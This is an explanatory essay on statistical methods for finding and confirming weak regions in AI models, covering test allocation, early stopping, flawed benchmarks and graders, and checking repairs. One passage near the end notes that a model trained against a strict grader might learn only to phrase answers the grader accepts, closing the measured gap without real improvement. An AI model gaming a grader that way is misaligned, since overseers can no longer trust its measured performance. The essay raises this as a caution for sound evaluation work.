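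*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) extends non-inferiority tests to related cases. Another variant, *Suitability Filter* (2025), tests a classifier on new data by estimating the probability that each prediction is correct, without observing whether it is. The method therefore depends on those estimates being well calibrated, which they may not be in a weak region.

### Dividing a test budget

The best way to divide a fixed number of cases among regions depends on what the developer wants to know. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives two common rules from one calculation. The calculation minimises uncertainty, expressed as the sum of *aⱼ*/*nⱼ* over the regions, where *nⱼ* is the number of cases in region *j* and *aⱼ* measures how much that region matters. For a fixed total, the best *nⱼ* is proportional to √*aⱼ*.

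Let *πⱼ* be the region's share of real use and *Sⱼ* the standard deviation of its scores. Setting *aⱼ* = *πⱼ*² gives proportional allocation, with cases assigned in proportion to use. Setting *aⱼ* = *πⱼ*²*Sⱼ*² gives Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of the estimated overall error rate by moving cases to regions with more varied results. But a developer who wants to know every region's error rate equally well should set *aⱼ* = *Sⱼ*². For pass-or-fail scores, this gives regions similar numbers of cases unless some error rates are very low or very high.

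Suppose a detector has an error rate of 5% in clear weather, 20% in rain and 40% in snow, and these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of driving. The developer can test 600 cases:

| Allocation | Clear | Rain | Snow | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the snow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 480 | 90 | 30 | 1.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Neyman | 404 | 139 | 57 | 1.1 points | 6.5 points |
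| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |

Equal allocation makes the overall estimate slightly worse and the snow estimate far better. To get the overall error rate from such a test, the developer must weight each region's error rate by its share of use. The raw average of the 600 results would be about 22%, but the true overall rate is 9%.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing the standard deviations before the test. According to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), wrong guesses can make it less precise than simple random sampling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) estimates the standard deviations during the test and adjusts the allocation as results arrive.

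Splitting a small number of follow-up cases among many candidates weakens every test. With 200 cases and three candidates whose true error rates are all 30%, each candidate has about a 47% chance of being confirmed. With two candidates the chance is 68% each, and with one it is 95%. On average, testing three confirms 1.4 weaknesses and testing two confirms almost as many, but a failure to confirm is much more informative when only two are tested. The developer might therefore test only the candidates where failures would do the most harm.

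Adaptive allocation uses each result to choose the next test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied it in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using 824 recorded attempts by an airline-booking agent at 70 scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. At every step it draws a random rate from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, runs the scenario with the highest product and updates that scenario's distribution. Scenarios with few results have wide distributions, so the method still tries them occasionally. The best version also predicts failure rates from features such as whether the task involves a payment.

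With 50 attempts, this version found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. It used 2.8% of its attempts on scenarios that never failed, while equal allocation used 34%. A simpler rule that usually picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate reached 82%. With 700 attempts, equal allocation reached 81% and all the adaptive methods reached nearly 100%.

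The measure favours finding the same failure repeatedly, because a second failure in a scenario counts as much as the first even though it reveals no new weakness. About 44 of the 50 attempts failed, but Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures need not mean more varied ones. They also warn that a scenario with few attempts is "unexamined", not safe. Adaptive allocation is therefore better for finding candidate weak regions than for confirming them. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that ordinary tests such as the t-test become invalid when earlier results determine where the next cases come from.

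### Special scenarios or ordinary miles?

Developers of self-driving cars face the allocation problem on a large scale. In mile-based testing, the car meets situations as often as they occur in real use. In scenario-based testing, testers divide driving conditions into subdomains, such as "a pedestrian crosses in snow", and test each one deliberately.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare the two with a simple model borrowed from research on software testing. A car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share *q* of ordinary driving situations. If any test triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely. After *t* random tests, the expected failure rate is

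*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*

In scenario-based testing, if each test in subdomain *i* has probability *dᵢ* of triggering the fault and the subdomain gets *tᵢ* tests, the expected failure rate is *q* times the product of (1 − *dᵢ*)^*tᵢ* over all subdomains.

If the fault is equally easy to trigger in every subdomain, dividing the tests among them achieves nothing by itself. Scenario-based testing is better only if its scenarios are harder than ordinary driving, so that each test is more likely to trigger the fault.

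If the fault lies in a single subdomain, the result depends on how common that subdomain is. Take a fault that affects one driving situation in a thousand, and a budget of 1,000 tests. The testers can choose situations at random or run 50 tests in each of 20 subdomains:

| The faulty subdomain's share of driving | Chance that one test there triggers the fault | Fault escapes random tests | Fault escapes equal testing of subdomains |
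|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% | 37% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 37% | 90% |

Equal testing helps when the faulty subdomain makes up less than 1/20 of driving, because the subdomain then gets more tests than random sampling would give it. When the fault lies in a common subdomain, most of the tests go to rare subdomains that don't contain it. Putting all 1,000 tests in a single 1% subdomain is riskier still, because they would almost certainly reveal the fault if it were there but would miss it anywhere else. A developer therefore needs evidence from a discovery set, or a good engineering reason, before putting most of the tests in one region.

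Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults could reduce the failure rate less than removing one fault that often causes failures. A rare region may still deserve the effort if failures there could kill someone, but the model counts all failures equally. It also assumes that every repair works perfectly, which makes each discovery look more valuable than it would be in practice.

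### Stopping a test early

A developer who tests in batches will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary p-value doesn't allow this, because each look at the data is another chance to cross the threshold by luck, and a tester who stops at the first crossing never sees the later results that might have reversed it. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, calculates the chance of a false positive when two equally good treatments are compared with repeated two-sided 5% tests. The chance rises from 5% with one look to 8% with two, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited looks it approaches 100%.

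A group-sequential test fixes the number of looks in advance and sets a stricter threshold for each one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic methods. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, which is a p-value of about 0.016 for five looks and a total two-sided level of 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes it very hard to stop early but keeps the last threshold close to the usual 0.05. Its thresholds for the same five looks are about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. Pocock's method stops sooner if the weakness is large, but it loses more power than O'Brien–Fleming if the test runs to the end.

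With an e-value, the tester can check the results after every case without planning the number of checks in advance. The e-value works like a gambler's capital in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. To test whether a region's error rate is 30% rather than 20%, the tester starts with a capital of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and each success by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The tester can therefore stop and report a weakness as soon as the capital reaches 20. Ten failures in the first 20 cases raise it to 15.2, and a failure on the next case raises it to 22.8, which ends the test.

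If the true rate is 40%, this test needs about 39 cases on average. If the rate is 30%, it needs slightly over 110, which is no fewer than the fixed test with 80% power needs. The saving is clearer if the tester also bets in the other direction, stopping when the capital falls to 1/20 because the data favour 20% over 30%. A fixed test with a 5% error rate in both directions needs about 200 cases. The two-way version needs slightly over 100 on average if the true rate is either 20% or 30%, and about 180 if it is 25%. Some runs will take much longer than average, so a tester with a limited budget may still run out of cases before reaching a conclusion.

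Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a sequential test called STEP for robots, where every trial takes a person's time. The tester sets a maximum number of trials beforehand, and STEP calculates when to stop within it. On a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of trials and another in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum. On a cleaning task, a single policy succeeded in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed 8 to 13 trials under each condition to detect the difference.

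STEP was inconclusive for smaller gaps. On a task where the robot puts a carrot on a plate, it could not separate success rates of 59% and 68% in one comparison, or 68% and 76% in another, after 100 trials per side. A fixed test with 80% power would need about 350 trials per side to detect a 9-point gap between such rates. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise finds that comparing similar models may take almost the full benchmark.

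E-values also remain valid when the tester changes regions during the test, as long as the tester places each bet before seeing its result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to search and test at the same time. The null hypothesis is that every region with at least 5% of the cases meets a required accuracy. After each result, the tester may choose another suspicious region to sample, and the capital carries over. If the capital reaches 20, the tester can conclude that at least one of these regions falls below the required accuracy. This does not confirm which one, so a developer who wants to repair the "snow" region still needs to test it separately.

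A second e-value tests whether the model has passed. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak region within a set number of cases, so the test can't give a verdict before reaching that number. The audit may also end with neither verdict. In simulations with a weakness planted in chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where it was could detect it with 15 to 25 cases, but audits that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the same model. Such a pass is statistically correct because it means only that this auditor's strategy did not lead to a weak region. It shows that the model is sound only if the strategy would have found any weakness that existed.

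In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct confidence intervals that remain valid after every question. They also use earlier models' results to choose informative questions, which should narrow the intervals faster, but choosing questions at random worked better on some datasets. The intervals narrowed more slowly when predictions were poor or when some questions had a very small chance of being selected.

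### What each verdict cost in a driving study

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, estimated how many images each conclusion about a driving policy requires. They took real street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each, one without the pedestrian and one with night-like lighting. Six published policies planned a route for every version. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 170 frames that all six policies shared and measured how much each result varied with sample size.

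The lighting test compares how far the planned route moves when the pedestrian is removed with how far it moves when the light is changed. Removing the pedestrian should matter more, but for all six policies it moved the route only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as changing the light did. Establishing that this ratio was below 1 took at most 14 frames.

Another test compares the distance that a policy plans to drive with the distance that the human driver covered. Four policies planned between 0.5 and 2.2 times the human distance, and 51 frames were enough to show that each differed from the human. Showing a difference for AutoVLA, at 1.01 times the human distance, or Alpamayo-1.5, at 1.13, would take an estimated hundreds to thousands of frames. The required number grows with the square of the ratio of the spread to the gap from the threshold, so it becomes very large for a policy that behaves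 almost like the human. An equivalence test needs far fewer frames here. AutoVLA's 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 1.11, entirely inside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that the researchers treat as acceptable, so the existing frames already show that it plans roughly the human distance.

The question that needed the most frames was whether seeing the pedestrian makes the plan safer. Yang and colleagues score this from −1 to 1, using only cases where the plan made without seeing the pedestrian would pass within a metre of them. The policies scored 0.00 to 0.10, while the human driver's actual route scored 0.57. Showing that a policy's score differs from zero would take an estimated 57 to 1,326 frames, depending on the policy. SimLingo has no estimate because its score was almost exactly zero. For four policies, the estimate exceeds the 170 available frames, and the curve fitted poorly where few frames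 called for a reaction.

Even the small numbers may be too low for a new test. The researchers drew frames at random, but a few dozen frames came from only 3 to 13 recorded scenes, so the frames are not independent. The calculation also uses the effect sizes observed in these frames, which a developer would not know beforehand.

To check some of their conclusions on a second sample, the researchers fixed seven predictions from 88 frames recorded in Boston and tested them on 148 from Singapore. The lighting result held for every policy covered by the predictions. They had also predicted that the upper confidence limit of each policy's safety score would stay below 0.15. Two policies scored below that in Singapore, at 0.09 and 0.11, but their upper limits were 0.18 and 0.20, so the prediction failed. With 148 frames, the researchers could not rule out a larger response to pedestrians.

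## Could the fault lie in the test and not in the model?

A fresh sample removes bad luck, but not a measuring fault that affects the new cases too. Suppose the reference answers for a set of dash-cam photos are wrong because labelers often mistake other snow-covered signs for stop signs. Every snowy sample will then count the detector as missing stop signs that aren't there, and more photos will only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong figure. The fault may also lie in the grader or the test conditions, or the cases may contain too little information for any model to get them right.

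### Wrong reference answers

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review every question from four benchmarks where the original grading had rejected all attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. For each one, an expert decided whether the question or its reference answer was defective, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the model was wrong.

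| Benchmark | Apparent failures | Defective question or reference answer | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures (5%) were real. A typical defect, from another benchmark in the audit, was a question that asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use. The conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

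A developer who treated each benchmark as a region would have seen a large weakness on PRISM-Physics, where GPT-5.6-Sol's error rate was 87%, compared with 17% on UGPhysics. After the corrections, the rates were 5.4% and 7.9%. These corrected rates are probably too low, because the experts looked for defective questions to drop only among the failures. But even if every dropped question counts as a failure, the rates are 30% and 24.5%, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to less than 6.

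Wrong reference answers can also hide a gap between a model's performance on two subjects. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised parts of 15 older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, in which every remaining error should be the model's. They gave each question to several language models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected the reference answer, or removed the question if it was ambiguous or contradictory. This eliminated 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, two sets of school word problems, but only 5% on high-school maths. Before the revision, the average error rates were similar, at 6.3% on SVAMP and about 7.6% on high-school maths. Afterwards they were 1.6% and 7.3%, so the models were much weaker at high-school maths than at SVAMP.

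The cleaner data also exposed narrower weaknesses. On newly generated questions asking which of two events happened second, three of the models answered with the first event over 85% of the time. But the method misses a defective question if every model's answer matches the question's reference answer.

For coding tasks, hidden tests take the place of a reference answer. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. Some tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned, and some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour, which makes a model look weak. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete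 work could pass and a real weakness could stay hidden. Engineers and a researcher working with AI agents separately reviewed the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The engineers, five to a task, chose insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the researcher chose it in 4.1%. Neither review could count faults in the other 445 tasks.

A benchmark may rank models correctly and still give misleading error rates. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (the correlation was 0.96). If most of the defective tasks belong to one region, every agent will look weak there.

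With results from many models, a developer can find suspicious reference answers without reading every question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones do. They write the chance that a model of ability *θ* matches the reference answer as

P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

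Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the curve changes with ability, *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference answer, and *d* is the chance that a very strong one does. The curve is fitted twice for each question, with *d* = 1 and with *d* = 0. If *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models match the reference answer less often, so that answer is probably wrong.

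The study used 114 models and about 19,000 questions. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious reference answers to be wrong. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer did almost as well, at 91.5%. However, GPT-5.4 reached its verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share would make a correct reference answer look wrong. A person should therefore still read the flagged questions.

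Test defects are a much bigger problem in some benchmarks than in others. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a maths benchmark. By contrast, *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language tests, traced 342 wrong responses to defective questions and 5,158 to a lack of knowledge or a failure to apply it.

### Graders that are stricter in one region

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, both in a region and elsewhere. The grader makes no mistakes elsewhere, but in the region it rejects 15% of correct answers, perhaps because they are formulas that can be written in several ways. The measured error rate in the region is then 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 32%, which is 12 points higher than elsewhere even though the model is equally accurate in both. With 400 fresh cases on each side, that gap would be nearly four standard errors from zero.

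In general, if *p* is the true error rate, *f* the share of correct answers the grader rejects and *a* the share of wrong answers it accepts,

measured error rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Someone who knows *f* and *a* for a region can recover the true rate:

*p* = (measured error rate − *f*) / (1 − *a* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.32 − 0.15)/0.85 = 20%. Wrongful rejections distort the results more as models improve, because a better model gives more correct answers for the grader to reject. If the true error rate were 5%, the measured rate would be about 19% with the same grader.

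Rule-based graders, which compare the text or form of an answer with the reference, can be far worse than this. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a standard rule-based checker that graded 67% of responses correctly in a test set where exactly half the responses were correct. It failed mainly on answers that were equivalent to the reference but written differently. If all its mistakes were of that kind, it rejected about two thirds of the correct answers.

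Language models make better graders, but their accuracy also depends on the task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), these graders were right about 96% of the time overall but only 62 to 66% on ambiguous cases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the grader tended to reject correct answers when the reference answer was short and the model's answer gave more detail. Questions with short reference answers would therefore look like a weak region.

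Graders can also be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the three best small graders' mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. The correct answers they rejected were concentrated in general reasoning and in competition maths, where some correct solutions used unusual notation. In one group of agent tests, Saban found that the success rate based on a model grader's verdicts differed by 73 to 100 points from the rate measured by running the code.

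Adding a second grader catches only some of these mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models and found that their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was especially strict on coding, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements. The small overlap suggests that a second grader would catch many errors. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one grader had got wrong with high confidence, and the models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Both results can hold because confident errors are more likely to come from something in the case, such as misleading wording or a wrong human label.

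A stronger check is to have people regrade a sample of answers from the region and its comparator without knowing which group each answer came from. The sample should include answers that the grader accepted. Rechecking only the region's failures can lower its measured error rate but never raise it, and leaves grading mistakes in the comparator uncorrected.

### Prompt format and test conditions

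Some weaknesses disappear when the tester asks the same question in another way or reads the answer differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the same questions in 12 prompt formats. One scoring method compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ranged from 25 to 90% across formats, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The first method could therefore make a region look very weak if all its questions share a format that happens to lower the score.

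Using a language model wasn't essential. On a maths benchmark, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave results that were just as stable.

Format still affects individual answers. People checked the models' answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, in all 12 formats. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. This was true of only 52% of the questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average can stay stable while many answers change, so a small region should be tested in several formats even with a good grader.

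In other tests, format hardly matters. *ArgGYM* (2026), which tests reasoning about conflicting arguments, analysed 11,671 failed answers and found that only 6 failed solely because of their format.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when the agent stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the information supplied to the agent affected the score more than the choice of model on all four tasks. An agent may therefore fail on database tasks because its harness describes the database tool poorly, which is much easier to fix than the model.

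Time and memory limits can also create weak regions, since they mostly affect large tasks. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource limits. Scores under the highest and lowest limits differed by 6 points. Raising the limits up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious crashes, while raising them further let agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits by running the tasks with ample resources, then choosing limits that don't affect the scores.

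To check for such effects, the developer can rerun the region and its comparator with a different harness or higher limits and see whether the gap changes. One run under each condition isn't enough, because Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of up to 6 points between runs of the same setup. If a memory limit causes the failures and the real product has the same limit, users will face them too, but retraining the model may be the wrong fix.

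Failures without an answer are the easiest to recognise. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic tasks, 95% of 5,823 failed attempts were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% reached the output limit and 0.1% came from errors in the testing software. The last three causes explained few failures overall, but the output limit could still matter if most of the attempts that reached it came from one small region. *Humanity's First Exam* reasonably counts refusals as failures because the tasks are harmless, but a refusal needs a different fix from a wrong answer.

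### Cases that no model could get right

A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital may do badly for one group because the records don't contain what matters, such as whether anyone looks after the patient at home. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's average error into three parts. For squared errors,

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

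Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available information. Bias is the distance between that best prediction and the average prediction of models trained by the chosen method on different samples. Variance measures how much those models' predictions differ. Error rates can be split into the same three parts, but with more complicated weights.

The repair depends on which part differs between two regions. If they differ in bias, a more flexible model may help, and if they differ in variance, more training data may help. If they differ in noise, a model can equalize their error rates only by doing worse than it could in one of them, so the developer has to collect new information about each case.

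A developer can estimate variance fairly easily by retraining the model on resampled data, but noise is hard to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the best possible classifier is usually unavailable. Noise cancels out when the developer compares two models that predict from the same information, so the developer can at least tell which has more avoidable error.

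If the tested model fails on 30% of a region and a reference model fails on 10% with the same inputs, at least 20 points of the error are avoidable. Human results work the same way if the people see only what the model sees. If all the models and people fail, the evidence that the tested model is at fault is weaker, because the cases may be impossible, the reference answers may be wrong, or people and models may share a weakness.

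Chen, Johansson and Sontag also suggest training the model on increasing amounts of data. The error rate with *n* training cases typically follows a curve of the form

error rate = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

where *δ* is the level that more data of the same kind can't reduce. Suppose the error rate in a region is 40% with 1,000 training cases, 30% with 4,000 and 25% with 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the part above 20%, so *δ* is 20% and more data can remove only another 5 points. But *δ* includes bias as well as noise, so another type of model might do better. It is also hard to estimate when the curve is still falling steeply.

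Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, offers a test that needs only one trained model and its predictions. The method sorts the cases by a property such as age and takes each case's residual *R*, which is the prediction minus the true value. It subtracts the average residual from each one and keeps a running total. If the model is equally biased at all ages, the total wanders around zero. If it underestimates young people and overestimates older ones, the total moves steadily away from zero and then back. The test statistic is

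*S* = largest absolute running total / (*σ*√*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the residuals. For a single test at the 5% level, *S* must exceed 1.358. Suppose an automatic scorer marks 500 essays, and its residuals are 0.3 points lower on average for the younger half of the writers. With *σ* = 0.52, the running total reaches 250 × 0.15 = 37.5 and *S* is 3.2.

The method then removes any difference in averages and repeats the test on the squared residuals to check whether the prediction errors vary more in one region. In simulations with 500 cases, it correctly identified 89% of the differences in bias alone, 83% of those in variance alone and 80% of those in both. When there was no difference, it correctly found none 96% of the time.

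The method did less well on census data. Debelak raised an income model's predictions for people under 25 and added random noise to its predictions for people working over 55 hours a week. The method found both faults but reported each as a mixture of bias and variance. A slower version based on shuffling classified both correctly. Debelak attributes the misclassification to the large sample, which makes even minor differences statistically significant.

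A more basic problem is that FairTree's "variance" is the spread of one model's errors, which includes noise. Suppose half the people in one region and a tenth in another have high incomes, and nothing in the data shows which people do. The best possible predictions are 0.5 and 0.1, and the residuals then have variances of 0.25 and 0.09. With enough cases, FairTree would report a difference in variance, even though no model could do better. Debelak says such a result often signals too little or poor-quality data for the group, but more of the same data wouldn't help here. The developer would need the learning curve or a reference model to tell the two situations apart.

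The claim that a region is naturally harder needs checking. Some researchers have attributed differences in models' accuracy on men's and women's chest X-rays to anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes later experiments that suggest the datasets are responsible instead. Possible causes include label errors, recording quality and other differences between the groups.

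### Which checks come first

Costs vary, but a sensible order is usually:

1. **Count the failures without an answer.** The logs already show refusals, timeouts, crashes and cut-off outputs.
2. **Read some answers.** Ten failures may be enough to reveal a serious fault. In the example of the strict grader, 37.5% of the region's failures are really correct answers, so ten of them would include at least one such answer 99% of the time.
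3. **Regrade the saved answers.** A second grader or a better matching rule needs no new runs of the tested model, and people can check a sample of the verdicts.
4. **Rerun the region and its comparator.** Several runs with other prompt formats, tools and limits cost computing time but little expert time.
5. **Ask experts to check the questions and reference answers.** This can be slow, as the audit with five engineers per task shows.
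6. **Find out whether the cases are solvable.** This may require another model, human results, retraining or new measurements.

A developer can do a check earlier if the failures suggest it is needed. For example, if several answers look correct but contradict the reference answers, an expert should review those questions before the developer does any reruns.

These checks should come before any repair because a faulty test gives the repair a faulty target. Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score higher on a flawed benchmark can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. A model trained against the strict grader might learn only to write its formulas in the form the grader accepts. That would close the measured gap, even though the model was never weaker in that region.

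If a check finds a fault, the developer should correct it in both the region and the comparator, then measure the gap again. If the developer revises the scoring rule after seeing the confirmation results, the rule is no longer fixed in advance, so the corrected test also needs fresh cases.

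## Does confirming a weakness first lead to better repairs?

Confirming a weakness uses time and cases that a developer could spend on repairs. It is worth doing if it leads to better repairs or fewer useless ones. To find out whether it does, the developer needs a reliable way to tell if a repair has worked, and simply retesting the weak region isn't reliable.

### The false repair

A region that a developer picked for its bad score will probably score better next time even if nobody changes the model, as with the worst of the 40 equal regions. The result is a false repair, in which anything the developer did in between seems to have worked.

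Rerunning only the failed cases is even worse, because their results can only stay the same or improve. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a service agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-max, on 261 tasks in retail, airline booking and banking. The agent failed 123 of them, and the researchers reran each of those up to three times, with different kinds of help between attempts.

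| Help between attempts | Failed tasks resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 43% |
| The result of the last attempt | 48 | 39% |
| The agent's own reflections on its mistakes | 55 | 45% |
| A diagnosis by separate software | 74 | 60% |
| The same diagnosis, plus corrections during the run | 85 | 69% |

Retrying without help resolved 43% of the failures, including 23 of the 26 in retail. Without that baseline, self-reflection would appear to fix almost half the failures. The separate diagnosis did help, resolving 21 more tasks than retrying alone.

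Rerunning a model on the problems it failed can make it look repaired when nothing has changed. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 was given 18 flawed problems that it should have rejected. It rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in an identical second run, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. In the second run, it caught three flaws it had missed before and missed four it had caught. A developer who reran only the nine misses would have counted three repairs, even though the model had not changed.

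The remedy is to run the repaired model and the unchanged one on the same fresh cases, chosen without looking at either model's results, so that luck in the first test can't favour the repaired model. The test conditions must also match those in which the repair has to work. In *Can a Short Video Clip Verify a Model Fix?* (2026), a new model seemed to fix 116 questions when tested on a short clip from the video, but only 51 of those fixes (44%) held up on the full 64-frame test.

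### McNemar's test

As with the matched photos of stop signs, only the cases where the two versions differ show which is better. Let *b* be the number of cases the repair fixed and *c* the number it broke. In 1947, Quinn McNemar published a test based on the same coin-toss reasoning. For *b* larger than *c*, its exact two-sided form is

p-value = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *c*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*)

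In one of the repairs by Liu and colleagues, a small model's accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, rose from 49.2% to 79.7%. The repair fixed 45 cases and broke 6. Those figures imply 128 questions:

| | Repaired model right | Repaired model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 57 | 6 |
| Original model wrong | 45 | 20 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 6 in 51 coin tosses, which is about 2 in 100 million. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation:

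*χ*² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here that is 38²/51, or 28.3, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 10 million. The exact version is safer when few cases differ. With *n* cases, the 95% interval for the gain is approximately

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × sqrt(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

so the gain on ChartQA is 30 points, with an interval from 21 to 40.

Counting only the repaired failures can mislead. In the video study's preliminary check of 64 questions, the new model correctly answered 10 of the 44 questions the old model had failed, a repair rate of 23%. It also failed 7 of the 20 questions the old model had answered correctly. McNemar's test, which compares the 10 repairs with the 7 new failures, gives a p-value of 0.63, so the check provides no evidence that the new model is better.

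### EvalRx: diagnosis, repair and a sealed test

The ChartQA repair came from EvalRx, the automated system that Liu and colleagues released in October 2026. The system, run by a coding agent, divides the labelled cases into an exploration set and a sealed set. It takes many measurements on the exploration cases, such as whether the model's answer changes when the question is reworded. It then tests which measurements are associated with failure, using a Benjamini–Hochberg correction or a version of it for e-values.

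EvalRx uses the results to write one to three hypotheses as contracts, which it freezes before testing. Each contract specifies the suspected mechanism, a rule for which cases it covers, the expected direction of the effect, the measurement and statistical test, the minimum effect, and the kind of evidence required. The evidence may be observational or may have to come from an intervention, such as changing the input.

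A hypothesis is "supported" if the effect is in the expected direction, reaches the minimum size and remains significant after correction, and the test followed the protocol. It is "refuted" if the evidence contradicts the prediction, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

EvalRx then looks for a repair, starting with the least invasive tier that could address the diagnosis:

| Tier | What changes | Example |
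|---|---|---|
| L1 | The input | A reworded prompt |
| L2 | The procedure around the model | Several calls to the model, or an extra tool |
| L3 | The computation inside the model, but not its weights | Shifting the model's attention |
| L4 | The model's weights | Fine-tuning, which needs a person's approval |

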